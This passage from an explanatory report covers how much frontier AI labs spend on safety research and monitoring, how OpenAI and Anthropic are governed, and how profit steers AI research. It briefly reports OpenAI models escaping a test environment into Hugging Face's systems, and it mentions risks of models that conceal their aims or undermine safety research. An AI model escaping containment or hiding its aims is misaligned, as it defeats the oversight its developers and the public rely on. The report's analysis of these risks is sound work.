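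OpenAI has since closed two more teams with related purposes. The AGI Readiness team, which advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for very capable AI, closed in October 2024 when its head, Miles Brundage, left. The Mission Alignment team, formed in September 2024, explained the company's mission to staff and the public. OpenAI disbanded it in February 2026, reassigned its six or seven members, and called the change a routine reorganisation. Neither team did research that used many chips, so their closures are weak evidence of how much technical safety work OpenAI pays for. The refusals that Kahn's sources described are better evidence, though those sources are on one side of a dispute.

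### Anthropic's 6%

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* appeared in September 2026, days after the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a coordinated slowdown. It covers how much of Anthropic's AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its compute. Anthropic chose to measure compute partly because it is "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). An outside auditor could therefore use the same measurement to check whether labs were keeping to an agreement.

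Anthropic found that about 6% of the compute it used for AI research and development from 13 to 20 July 2026 went to safety research, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic also reported that safety's share was about 12% in the part of this research that AI carries out.

Anthropic calls the 6% estimate conservative because it excludes research that improves both capability and safety, as well as the compute used to run safety classifiers (models that screen for misuse). Anthropic adds that safety research usually needs much less compute than training a frontier model, so the share of compute a lab spends on safety doesn't directly measure its safety effort. The 12% figure would fit this explanation if the largest training runs mostly fall outside the research that AI carries out.

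A single week is a small sample. For example, a lab might use 6 units of compute on safety research and 94 on other research and development. If a large training run ends and the 94 falls to 54, safety's share rises from 6% to 10% with no change in safety research. Anthropic chose the week, and nobody outside the company has checked the result. It plans to give evaluators from several organisations about as much access as its own risk assessment teams have, partly so that they can monitor such figures.

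Still, there is some reason to believe the number, because it is unflattering. A company that only wanted to look careful could have counted the work that serves both purposes and reported a much higher share. But Amodei was arguing at the time that labs should slow down together, and a low figure could help that argument.

What 6% comes to in dollars depends on Anthropic's total spending and on how much of it pays for research. By Josh You's estimate, the company's bill for compute and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, a rate of about $40 billion a year. Assume that between 40% and 75% of this went to research and development. The upper figure is close to the 73% in the lab accounts that Gan cites. The lower one is a guess, and allows for free users, idle chips and monitoring. The calculation is then

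$40 billion × 40% × 6% = $0.96 billion

at the low end, and

$40 billion × 75% × 6% = $1.8 billion

at the high end. So Anthropic was probably spending on safety research compute at a rate of roughly $1–1.8 billion a year, which is 2.4–4.5% of its whole compute bill and slightly below the share in Gan's model. This assumes that the July week was typical and that an hour of compute costs the same whatever Anthropic uses it for. If safety researchers get older and cheaper chips, the true cost is lower. Salaries would come on top.

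By this estimate, Anthropic now spends at least twice as much on compute for safety research as the $433 million it spent on all compute in 2023.

### The cost of monitoring

In August 2026, OpenAI published a very different figure, the compute cost of a new monitoring system for its riskiest work. It started this monitoring after its models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. The monitoring adds about 20% to the compute cost of the work it covers, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. OpenAI said it would not bill customers for the extra compute.

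This 20% is a percentage of the compute used by the monitored work only. If that work takes up a tenth of OpenAI's compute, monitoring adds about 2% to the total. Even if OpenAI monitored everything, the monitors would use about 17% of its compute (20 units out of every 120). The figure is unrelated to the 20% that OpenAI promised in 2023, and it doesn't mean that OpenAI spends three times as much on safety as Anthropic.

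Spending on monitoring also achieves different things from spending on research. A monitor may catch an AI agent as it tries to leave its test environment, but the lab has to keep paying for monitoring as long as agents are running, and the cost rises as they do more. Research can produce a method that works on later models and that other labs can copy. A lab could spend heavily on monitoring and still learn little about why its models misbehave, or have an excellent research programme and fail to monitor its own agents.

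Anthropic also runs monitors. IT之家 describes one system that checks agents' actions before they happen. In August, it blocked about one in every 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. Another system checks finished work, flags around 100,000 transcripts a week for closer review, and passes the 50 or so most urgent to human reviewers. Most of this safety work is automated, so a count of safety staff would leave out almost all of it.

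Monitoring resembles the precautions in Armstrong and colleagues' race model. With a 20% overhead, a fixed number of chips can do only about five sixths as much of the monitored work. OpenAI accepted this reduction without any agreement that its rivals would do the same, whereas labs in the worst version of the race would not. But it did so after a public failure, when it had to consider customers, regulators and possible lawsuits.

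### Counting papers and people

Outsiders without access to a lab's compute records have tried counting its publications instead. For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke (2026) collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's, and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publications index. Finke used an AI model to estimate, from each title, the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. Finke then classified each item as safety or not, and estimated how each lab's share of safety work had changed over time.

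OpenAI's share had been rising and Google DeepMind's had risen slightly, while Anthropic's had clearly fallen. Finke concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company comes mostly from its work around 2023. If Finke were right, this would be good evidence for a race to the bottom, since Anthropic's revenue and its competition with OpenAI both grew greatly over the same years.

The data can't support that conclusion. A reader of *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* pointed out that the count missed much of Anthropic's safety research, which is posted on a separate alignment site. Finke agreed that a second version should include it. Another reader raised the more basic problem that labs rarely publish the research that makes their best models more capable. They have commercial reasons to keep it secret and fewer reasons to hide safety work, so a lab could double its capability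 research without changing its published safety share. Google DeepMind's safety share, by contrast, looks smaller because the company publishes a lot of scientific work unrelated to its chatbots. The count also gives a short blog post the same weight as a year-long project.

Staff counts partly make up for the secrecy about spending. In a March newspaper column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) suggests as a rough estimate that the people working to make AI safe might all fit on one transatlantic flight, which would be a few hundred people. Olson also compares investment in safety jobs to a rounding error beside the money that goes into more powerful models.

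A headcount of safety staff depends on who is included. An engineer who builds tests for dangerous abilities might have a safety title at one lab and an ordinary research title at another, and many people split their time between safety and other work. Headcounts are also becoming less informative as AI takes over more of the research. Anthropic estimated that by August 2026 its model Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. A safety team of 20 people with plenty of compute may now get more done than a team of 50 with very little.

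Much less is known about the other large American labs. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how the organisation estimates the total compute that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceX's xAI use for research and for running their models, but these totals don't separate out safety research. Finke left Meta and xAI out of the publication count because neither keeps a convenient list of its research. Safety researchers Finke knows at Google DeepMind seem to find it harder to get resources, or permission to publish, than their counterparts elsewhere, though this testimony is second-hand.

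Labs in general have become more secretive. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates AI developers out of 100 on what they disclose, rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. Stanford HAI lists compute among the main gaps in disclosure. Anthropic's disclosure is therefore an exception, and it would be unfair to treat its 6% as worse than figures other labs have not published.

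### What counts as safety research

Each of these measures needs a rule for deciding which work counts as safety, and a lot of work is hard to classify. Training a model to follow instructions is the clearest example. A model that does what people ask is less likely to cause harm by accident and is also a much better product. In 2022, OpenAI researchers used people's ratings of a model's answers to train it to follow instructions. Raters preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of a model more than 100 times its size. The method came partly from safety research and helped make ChatGPT possible.

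Customers will also pay for models that don't make things up or delete a user's files while trying to fix a program. Research into whether a model is hiding its intentions during tests has less commercial value today, though it could matter a great deal if models become able to escape human control.

Small changes to the rule can change the share a lot. If a tenth of Anthropic's research compute went to work that improves both safety and capability, counting all of it as safety would raise the company's share from 6% to 16%, and the dollar estimate above from $1–1.8 billion to about $2.6–4.8 billion. That difference is larger than the uncertainty about Anthropic's total research spending.

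The safety share a lab reports also depends on what it counts as safety and which total it uses. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives an invented example of a lab that uses 64% of its compute for capability research, 4% for research with little effect on capability, and 4% for classifiers that check for misuse. Serving customers takes most of the rest. The lab could truthfully report 4%, counting only the research with little effect on capability. It could also report 6% by leaving customers, classifiers and idle chips out of the total, or 8% by keeping the full total and adding the classifiers to the research.

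A lab has an incentive to define safety broadly, whether to impress the public or to get around a limit on capability research. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, seek a definition under which cutting "capabilities activities" would slow AI progress even if labs relabeled their projects. They also want experts to mostly agree on how to apply it. Counting everything an AI company does as capability work would meet all these conditions, but it would give labs no way to move compute into safety. Westover and Sheffield therefore allow exceptions and count doubtful cases as capability work, since they think it is worse to miss work that speeds up AI than to include some that doesn't.

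Dean and Larsen similarly count any work that makes models more capable as capability work, even if it also makes them safer. Anthropic's 6% excludes mixed work in much the same way. This is sensible for limiting the speed of AI development, but it is a poor measure of how much a lab cares about safety. Under this rule, a lab that spent a billion dollars making its coding agent refuse to delete important files might get no credit. Westover and Sheffield also treat work that uses little compute as negligible, which makes sense for a limit on compute but would be a mistake in a measure of effort.

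### Accounts that outsiders could audit

In November 2026, researchers at the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose scenario Gan used, proposed that labs publish regular accounts of their compute and let an independent auditor check them. The group wants AI development to slow down and designed the accounts mainly to enforce that. Readers could also use the accounts to answer many of the questions left open by Anthropic's figures for a single week.

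Dean and Larsen describe the process in four steps.

1. The lab records every job that runs on its chips, with the number of chip-hours, the type of chip, who ran it and, where relevant, which model and data it used. The record also links jobs together, so that an auditor can see which AI agent started an experiment.
2. The lab converts different chips into a common unit and sorts the jobs into capability work and everything else, using both AI and human reviewers. It also estimates how much of its compute sits idle.
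3. It publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks, along with its methods, likely errors and short descriptions of, say, 30 projects that it did not count as capability work. The lab picks these at random, and projects that use more compute are more likely to come up.
4. An outside auditor verifies the result.

The random sample partly solves the classification problem, because readers could use the 30 descriptions to judge whether a project that a lab called safety research was really an attempt to build a better product. Dean and Larsen want the accounts to appear first in the safety documents that California's 2025 law requires, and later in financial reports. False statements in financial reports can have serious legal consequences, so executives would have a reason to check the numbers before signing them.

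Lifland (2026) writes in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that an auditor must establish both that the chips it can see are doing what the lab claims and that the lab has no others. Without the second check, a lab could publish accurate accounts for its own data centres while running secret experiments on rented machines. Dean and Larsen worry most about such outside compute and about mislabelled capability work, and they point out that neither requires deliberate lying. If managers want the capability total to look small, staff who are unsure how to label a project have an obvious reason not to call it capability work.

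Dean and Larsen admit that a determined lab could defeat their basic version. They think auditors could keep the error to about 6% with extra checks. If that means 6% of a lab's compute, the error might be tolerable for enforcing a limit on capability research, which uses a large part of the total. But it would be too large for comparing two labs' safety research, because Anthropic's entire safety share is less than 6% by the estimate above.

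Besides the accounts, the proposal would move compute out of capability research. In a summary of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that capping this research at 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay by a year the point at which AI rapidly improves itself. In a milder illustration, capability research falls from 64% of a lab's compute to 19%. Serving customers rises from 19% to 51%, and other research and classifiers each rise from 4% to 11%. Most of the freed compute would go to customers, so a lab might earn more in the short run by slowing down, but it would give up the chance of a lead over rivals that didn't.

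### Why the share is low

A lab may give safety research a small share of its compute because it puts profit first. It may also do so because there are few good projects to fund, or because safety research needs people more than chips.

According to Leike and Kahn's sources, OpenAI's Superalignment team repeatedly asked for chips that it did not get. If good projects were scarce, the team would have had trouble using its budget instead. This is the best available evidence that commercial pressure held safety research back, and it happened while a nonprofit board controlled OpenAI. But it isn't conclusive, because managers may have refused the requests because they thought other projects were more promising, as managers often do. Records of which requests a lab turned down, and how it used the chips instead, would be more useful here than the overall share spent on safety.

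Anthropic's explanation is plausible, since studying a finished model usually takes far less compute than training one. But if safety research mainly needed people, it should have a much larger share of a lab's staff than of its compute. Olson's estimate suggests that its share of staff is also small, which counts against the explanation being complete, but the estimate is too rough to be strong evidence. The explanation should also become less convincing as AI agents do more of the research, because labs will increasingly be able to use compute to do work that now requires qualified people.

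These figures can't yet show whether competition reduces safety's share of research, because that would require tracking the share as rivals catch up, and Anthropic has published data for only one week. They also can't show whether Anthropic's founders behave differently from OpenAI's in the same market, since Anthropic reported a share of its research and OpenAI reported an overhead on its riskiest work. OpenAI's monitoring does fit the idea that labs spend most readily on failures that outsiders notice. But a developer with no interest in profit would probably have installed it too after an incident like the one at Hugging Face, so it is weak evidence about motive.

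If OpenAI had had no products to sell, it might well have given Superalignment its full 20%, since no customers would have been waiting for the same chips. But it would also have had far fewer chips, because its investors expected a return. At Anthropic, a fifth of all compute spending in 2023 would have been about $87 million, less than a tenth of what the company now appears to spend each year on compute for safety research. A lab with a 2023 budget and less interest in profit could therefore have given safety a much larger share and still have done much less safety research.

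Whether that would have been worse for the public depends on how the danger grows. If researchers can solve the problem of controlling AI once, the total amount of safety research matters most, and commercial growth has helped to pay for it. If every more capable model can fail in new ways, safety research has to keep up with capability research, and a billion dollars a year may buy less protection than $87 million would have bought in 2023.

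## Company structures meant to limit the profit motive

The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic expected commercial pressure to pull a frontier lab away from the public interest, so both tried to give final authority to people with no financial stake in the company. OpenAI put a nonprofit in charge, and Anthropic created a trust that chooses most of its directors.

### OpenAI's nonprofit and the firing of Sam Altman

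OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit, with Sam Altman and Elon Musk as co-chairs. Its founders argued that a lab with no need to earn a return could concentrate on benefiting people in general. But donations could not pay for the compute that large models needed, so in 2019 OpenAI set up a commercial subsidiary that could take investors' money, with a cap on their profits. The first investors could receive up to 100 times what they had put in, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. Someone who invested $10 million could take out $1 billion, so the cap would make no difference unless OpenAI became enormously valuable. A more important limit was that the nonprofit's directors governed the subsidiary and owed their duty to the mission, not to the investors.

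On 17 November 2023, those directors fired Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. According to *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026), nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, its largest investor. Altman returned four days later, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

Accounts of the directors' reasons differ. Gioino cites reports that safety was one of them. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) says an independent review blamed a breakdown in trust, not concern about safety. If the review is right, the episode was not a contest between safety and profit, but it still showed how weak the board was. The directors had full legal authority to fire Altman, and no court overturned their decision. But the staff could have rebuilt much of the lab at Microsoft, leaving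 the nonprofit in control of very little. Many employees also had a financial reason to want Altman back, since they were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion.

### What two states required of OpenAI

OpenAI's early plans for a new structure would have left the nonprofit mainly giving out grants, with little control over the business. But a charity can't simply hand its assets to investors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware supervise charities in their states and could have gone to court to block the plan. They allowed a revised version in October 2025, with conditions.

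OpenAI's commercial arm became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Its profits are no longer capped. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of the company but can appoint and remove every director. According to Stokel-Walker, OpenAI's memorandum with California also lets the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee order changes to safety procedures and halt the release of a model even if it meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. Delaware's attorney general also required the company's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, when deciding questions of safety and security.

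A group of OpenAI staff assesses each model's risks and recommends safeguards. Ordinarily, Altman, the chief executive, or someone he designates then decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The committee has to intervene to stop a release, and no such intervention has become public.

Whether the safety committee would step in depends on who sits on it and on the Foundation's board. Most of the Foundation's directors are also directors of the company, and Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, told Gioino that Altman selected the current board. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar who thinks the 2025 terms are stronger than the earlier proposals, said of the shared directors that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The two partial exceptions are Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee and serves only on the Foundation's board, and Paul Christiano, a safety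 researcher who joined that board in September 2026 and attends the company's board meetings without a vote.

Musk had meanwhile sued OpenAI, accusing its leaders of betraying the charity he had helped to fund. A federal jury ruled against him on 18 May 2026, and the conversion still stands. The state officials won more from OpenAI than Musk did, but they or their successors could give up what they won. Fried told Gioino that he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked for different terms should the structure make it hard to sell shares at a good price.

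### What a public benefit corporation's directors must do

Directors of an ordinary Delaware company already have wide freedom to spend money on safety, as long as they can argue that it helps shareholders in the long run. They risk losing in court when they openly put another aim first. In 2010, for example, a Delaware court cancelled a takeover defence at Craigslist because the directors had adopted it to protect the site's public-service culture and could not connect it to shareholders' returns.

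Public benefit corporations remove that difficulty. Their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company, and the company's stated purpose, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed to sell shares to the public. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

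Delaware law doesn't specify how much weight each of the three should get. Directors meet the duty if they inform themselves, have no conflict of interest, and avoid a decision so bad that no sensible person would approve it. If a lab could earn $5 billion by releasing a model now, but its safety staff wanted three more months to test it, a board that studied the question could defend either choice in court. The duty therefore rarely forces a lab to hold back.

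Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance. In a listed company, they need to hold 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At the $83 a share that investors paid in Anthropic's public offering, $2 million buys about 24,000 shares, so many funds could sue. People who own no shares cannot, even if the company's models put them in danger, though they can still claim compensation after an injury. Shareholders usually profit from speed, so they are less likely than people without shares to want more caution from the directors.

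Directors must also report to shareholders at least every two years on how well the company serves its public purpose. The law doesn't require an outside auditor. Anthropic intends to report annually. In its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), the company assesses itself under five headings, including "The technical problems of AI safety are solved", and the trust adds a commentary at the end.

### Anthropic's trust

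Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 to give some of this power to independent trustees. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped draft the original design as the company's outside lawyers, describe it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Anthropic chose the first trustees. Since then, the trustees have chosen their own successors for one-year terms, after consulting the company's directors and chief executive. The trustees hold no equity in Anthropic.

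In October 2026, Anthropic's trust had four trustees and one vacant seat, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The trustees were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Anthropic wants the trust to include expertise in AI safety, but none of the four built his reputation in that field. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI and supports stronger safety measures, calls the trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

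The trust's main power is to elect and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors. It gained its majority in April 2026, but one of its directors, Jay Kreps, resigned the next month. His seat was still empty in early October, according to the LessWrong post *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), so the trust lacked the majority it was entitled to for at least four months. During that time, the board had three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders, and Dario Amodei, as chief executive, could break ties.

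Anthropic divided its shares into five classes when it prepared to go public.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | 49.9% in total on general matters | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of three directors | No |
| T (one share) | The trust | Elects and removes four directors | No |
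| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |

The newest part is the founders' share, which Anthropic asked its shareholders to approve in September 2026, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. The founders keep their 50.1% even if they sell or give away nearly all their other stock, and each has pledged to give away 80%. If most of them can't agree on how to vote, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A holders' votes. The share disappears once the number of remaining founders has been below three for 90 days. Directors will then serve staggered three-year terms, which makes a hostile takeover slower, as KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains.

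Anthropic's trustees have no authority over strategy or day-to-day management, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). The company must warn them before certain major steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, and the trust could then try to stop the transfer through its directors. But Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule requiring management to defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model.

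Under the 2023 design, a large enough majority of shareholders could change or end the trust without the trustees' consent, and the required majority grew over time. Anthropic did not publish the trust agreement until it filed the S-1, so for three years outsiders couldn't judge how easily investors could do this. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* raised this concern well before the share sale. On Mowshowitz's reading of the S-1, the founders and employees can now overrule the trust if they act together. That would protect the company from impatient outside investors, but the founders and employees are the people the trust is meant to check.

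### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic warns in its S-1 filing that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and says that people within the company share this concern. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, counts about 94 pages of risks in the roughly 300-page filing. The risks include models that act harmfully without human intervention and models that conceal their aims. Anthropic also warns that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic accident, which supports the argument that liability gives labs too little reason to prevent very large harms.

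These warnings are weak evidence of the company's priorities. Shareholders can sue over risks that a company failed to mention, so lawyers have good reason to list as many as possible. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety, to look more like a normal business.

By Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to build better AI. It also tells them that its models increasingly carry out its safety research, and that a misaligned model (one whose aims differ from what its developers intended) "could undermine that work". Its business plan therefore increases one of the risks it warns investors about. In a 10 November amendment, Anthropic added that it had reached its own safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expects from future models. Mowshowitz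 reads the filing to mean that Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company, but would take the other steps to slow down only together with its competitors.

Anthropic's contracts also put pressure on whoever controls the board. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company had committed to spend $895.4 billion on compute, which is about 13 years of sales at its third-quarter revenue of $17 billion. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets. If the directors delayed a model for safety reasons and the company missed a target, public shareholders couldn't vote them out, but Anthropic might lose some of that money. *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026)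 suggests that investors ask whether the authority to pause a release would survive this situation. Anthropic could probably afford one such delay, since it had about $131 billion on hand, though a long one would be harder.

There is little sign that investors paid less for Anthropic because of these restrictions, although Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested in June that some might. Two days before the sale, the company planned to offer 825 million shares at $70–78 each, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). It eventually offered 980 million at $83, or about $81 billion in total, the largest initial public offering on record, according to the Associated Press. The shares rose 17% on their first day, 19 November. Nobody knows what an ordinary company with the same models would have sold for, but the structure did not stop Anthropic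 from raising money.

### The comparison with Ben & Jerry's

Fried and Idan Reiter, a doctoral candidate at Harvard Law School, argue in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* that directors with the power to override investors can hurt both the investors and the mission. Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000 under an agreement that let independent directors, who chose their own successors, overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. Gioino described the paper and interviewed Fried in June 2026.

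In 2021, those directors decided not to renew the licence of the company that sold Ben & Jerry's in Israel. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, several American states sold pension investments in Unilever, and its shares lost more than a fifth of their value over six months. In 2022, Unilever overrode the directors and gave the Israeli company permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls, so the directors' decision led to the outcome they most wanted to prevent. Unilever later spun off its ice cream business.

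Fried sees the same pattern at OpenAI. He says the directors who fired Altman thought he couldn't be trusted to lead a safe company, but Altman is still there, and those directors and many safety researchers are gone. Fried prefers Anthropic's structure because investors could end the trust if its directors went too far. The trustees know this, so he expects them to push the company in their direction but back off if investors strongly object.

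The best reply is that a power investors can cancel whenever it becomes expensive is useful only when safety is cheap, and most labs would take cheap precautions anyway. Fried's account of OpenAI also leaves out what the nonprofit achieved after the failed firing. As an ordinary startup, OpenAI could have dropped its public promises without asking anybody, but because a charity controlled it, two attorneys general could demand a safety committee with the power to halt releases. Fried does note that these officials require the Foundation to focus on safety, though he thinks its directors are no more constrained than they were in 2023.

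The comparison with Unilever is also imperfect, because the boycott doesn't explain the whole loss. A failed £50 billion bid for another company's consumer health business also hurt Unilever's shares in those six months. By Gioino's count, only three companies have ever had guardians of this kind, far too few to establish a pattern.

Fried's argument for Anthropic also needs updating, because he was describing a company whose investors could remove the trust. After the share sale, public investors have less than half of the general vote. If Mowshowitz is right, the founders and employees have the power to override the trustees, who now have to worry mainly about whether the founders will keep tolerating their decisions.

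### The researchers OpenAI dismissed

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation had found they broke its rules on handling sensitive information, according to the Associated Press. The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with the outside evaluator METR, and that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

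Both accounts could be partly true. A nonprofit lab would also need to protect confidential information, including information that would help someone misuse its models, so firing researchers for mishandling it doesn't by itself show a profit motive. To settle the dispute, outsiders would need to know what the researchers told METR, whether METR was allowed to have it, and whether OpenAI had punished similar breaches by staff who weren't raising concerns.

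Whoever is right, OpenAI's structure offers little protection to an employee in this position. The conditions set by the attorneys general cover directors, safety procedures and model releases, but not the jobs of people who find problems. California's 2025 AI law protects certain safety staff who report serious dangers to the authorities or to managers, but it doesn't cover reports to a private evaluator such as METR. These gaps weaken the safety committee, which can only halt a release if someone tells it what is wrong. Three researchers also lack the leverage that hundreds of employees had in 2023, when they forced the board to take Altman back by threatening to leave together.

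### Decisions and intentions

Amodei defended Anthropic's record in October 2026 after Nathan Calvin, a lawyer who campaigns for AI regulation, listed ways in which the company had behaved like any other lab. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) sets out Calvin's list and Amodei's. Calvin's includes $500 billion in compute deals, heavy spending on faster AI research, and Anthropic's dropped commitment to pause unilaterally. Amodei's includes strict filters against biological weapons, a delay to a model called Mythos, a refusal to sell to companies based in China, and support for regulation when it was politically risky. Amodei regards the compute deals and research spending as ordinary business, and admits that the company handled some other items on Calvin's list badly. Mowshowitz agrees that the decisions on Amodei's list required sacrifices, but thinks other considerations forced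 several of those decisions.

Most of these look like management decisions. No public evidence shows that the trust's directors imposed any of them on unwilling executives. An ordinary company controlled by the same seven founders might well have made the same choices, though its directors would have been more exposed to shareholder lawsuits. The clearest exception is the gift of about 5% of the company's stock, worth roughly $70 billion at the offer price, to Anthropic's own Public Benefit Fund. Few ordinary boards would give away so much of their shareholders' money, though the gift itself doesn't make a model safer.

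OpenAI's nonprofit has had a clearer effect on the company's ownership and rules. Because of it, the Foundation owns a quarter of OpenAI, and a committee outside the company has the legal right to stop a release. But neither that committee nor Anthropic's trust is publicly known to have stopped a model that executives wanted to sell. Until one of them does, a lab's caution depends mostly on its executives. Anthropic's founders have given themselves enough votes to stay in charge for many years.

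## Coding agents and medical AI compared

Trustees and directors can at most block a lab's releases. The lab's choice of projects may depend more on where its managers expect to make money. Comparing coding with medicine can test this, because the same companies work on both. People greatly need medicine, but coding has so far earned the labs far more.

### How expected returns steer invention

According to the theory of directed technical change, companies pursue the inventions they expect to be most profitable. The economist Daron Acemoglu developed the theory around 2000 from older work on induced innovation. An invention's profitability depends largely on how many people would buy it, how much each would pay, and how much of the benefit the inventor can keep. Suppose 1 million people would each pay $1,000 for a pill that stops hair loss, and 100 million patients could each pay $2 for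 a pill that kills a parasite. The hair-loss market is worth $1 billion, while the parasite market is worth only $200 million despite having 100 times as many buyers. If rivals could copy the parasite pill within a year, its inventor would earn even less.

Acemoglu and Joshua Linn tested the theory on American drugs in 2004, using changes in the population's ages, which drug companies can't influence. As the large generation born after the Second World War reached middle age, the market for drugs that middle-aged people take grew, and the market for young people's drugs shrank. When a category's potential market was 1% larger, companies brought out roughly 4% more new non-generic drugs in it.

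Suppose a lab has one spare research team and two possible projects. After costs, project A would earn the lab 100 and be worth 60 to society, while project B would earn it 30 and be worth 200. A might be worth less to society than to the lab because part of the 100 comes out of rivals' sales, or because customers later regret what they bought. B might be worth more because most of the people it helps can't pay much. A lab that wants profit would fund A. A government or charity could get it to choose B by offering a prize of just over 70, about half of the 140 that society would gain from the switch.

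If profit drives priorities, a lab with two spare teams would fund two profitable projects even if one made less money than the other. Labs would neglect a project if it would lose money, or if it competed with a more profitable one for something scarce. Frontier labs are short of compute and experienced researchers, so they can pass over a profitable medical project for a more profitable coding one.

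### Acemoglu and Restrepo on the wrong kind of AI

In *The Wrong Kind of AI?* (2020), Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo argue that companies steer AI too far towards replacing workers. A company can use AI to do tasks that people do now, or to create new tasks that make people more valuable, such as tailoring lessons to each pupil with the help of software. Both can raise productivity, but replacement lowers the demand for labour unless the savings are large enough to create other jobs.

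Acemoglu and Restrepo give several reasons why the market would automate too much. Wages are often higher than workers would accept, so a company gains more by removing a job than society does. A few large technology companies, whose business models suit automation, do much of the research. Taxes also favour machines. With Andrea Manera, they estimated that the United States taxed labour at about 25–33% and software and equipment at about 5%. If a worker would do a job for $75,000 and a machine would do it for $90,000, a 25% tax on what the employer pays brings the cost of the worker to $100,000, while a 5% tax brings the cost of the machine to about $95,000. The employer therefore buys the machine, even though it uses more resources.

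Acemoglu and Restrepo's historical evidence predates modern AI. They estimate that automation reduced demand for American labour by 0.48% a year between 1947 and 1987, while new tasks raised it by 0.47%. From 1987 to 2017, the figures were 0.70% and 0.35%. They inferred both effects from changes in wages and employment across industries, so the estimates depend on their model. It is also hard to tell in advance which kind of AI a company is building. A coding agent takes over work that programmers used to do, but it also lets someone who can't program make a useful tool, and cheaper software benefits everyone who buys it.

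If profit drives AI development priorities, programming is an obvious target because programmers are numerous and well paid. The United States had about 1.7 million software developers in 2024, with median pay of about $133,000, so employers were spending roughly $225 billion a year on their wages. A company whose AI could do a tenth of that work would have a market of over $20 billion a year in the United States alone.

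### What coding earns

Annualized revenue from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rose from about $2.5 billion in February 2026 to more than $14 billion by June, according to DoNews' *Codex开始“反杀”Claude Code了吗？* (2026). Growth then slowed sharply. The data firm TickerTrends put the figure at $15.1 billion on 10 August, only about 6% more than five weeks earlier.

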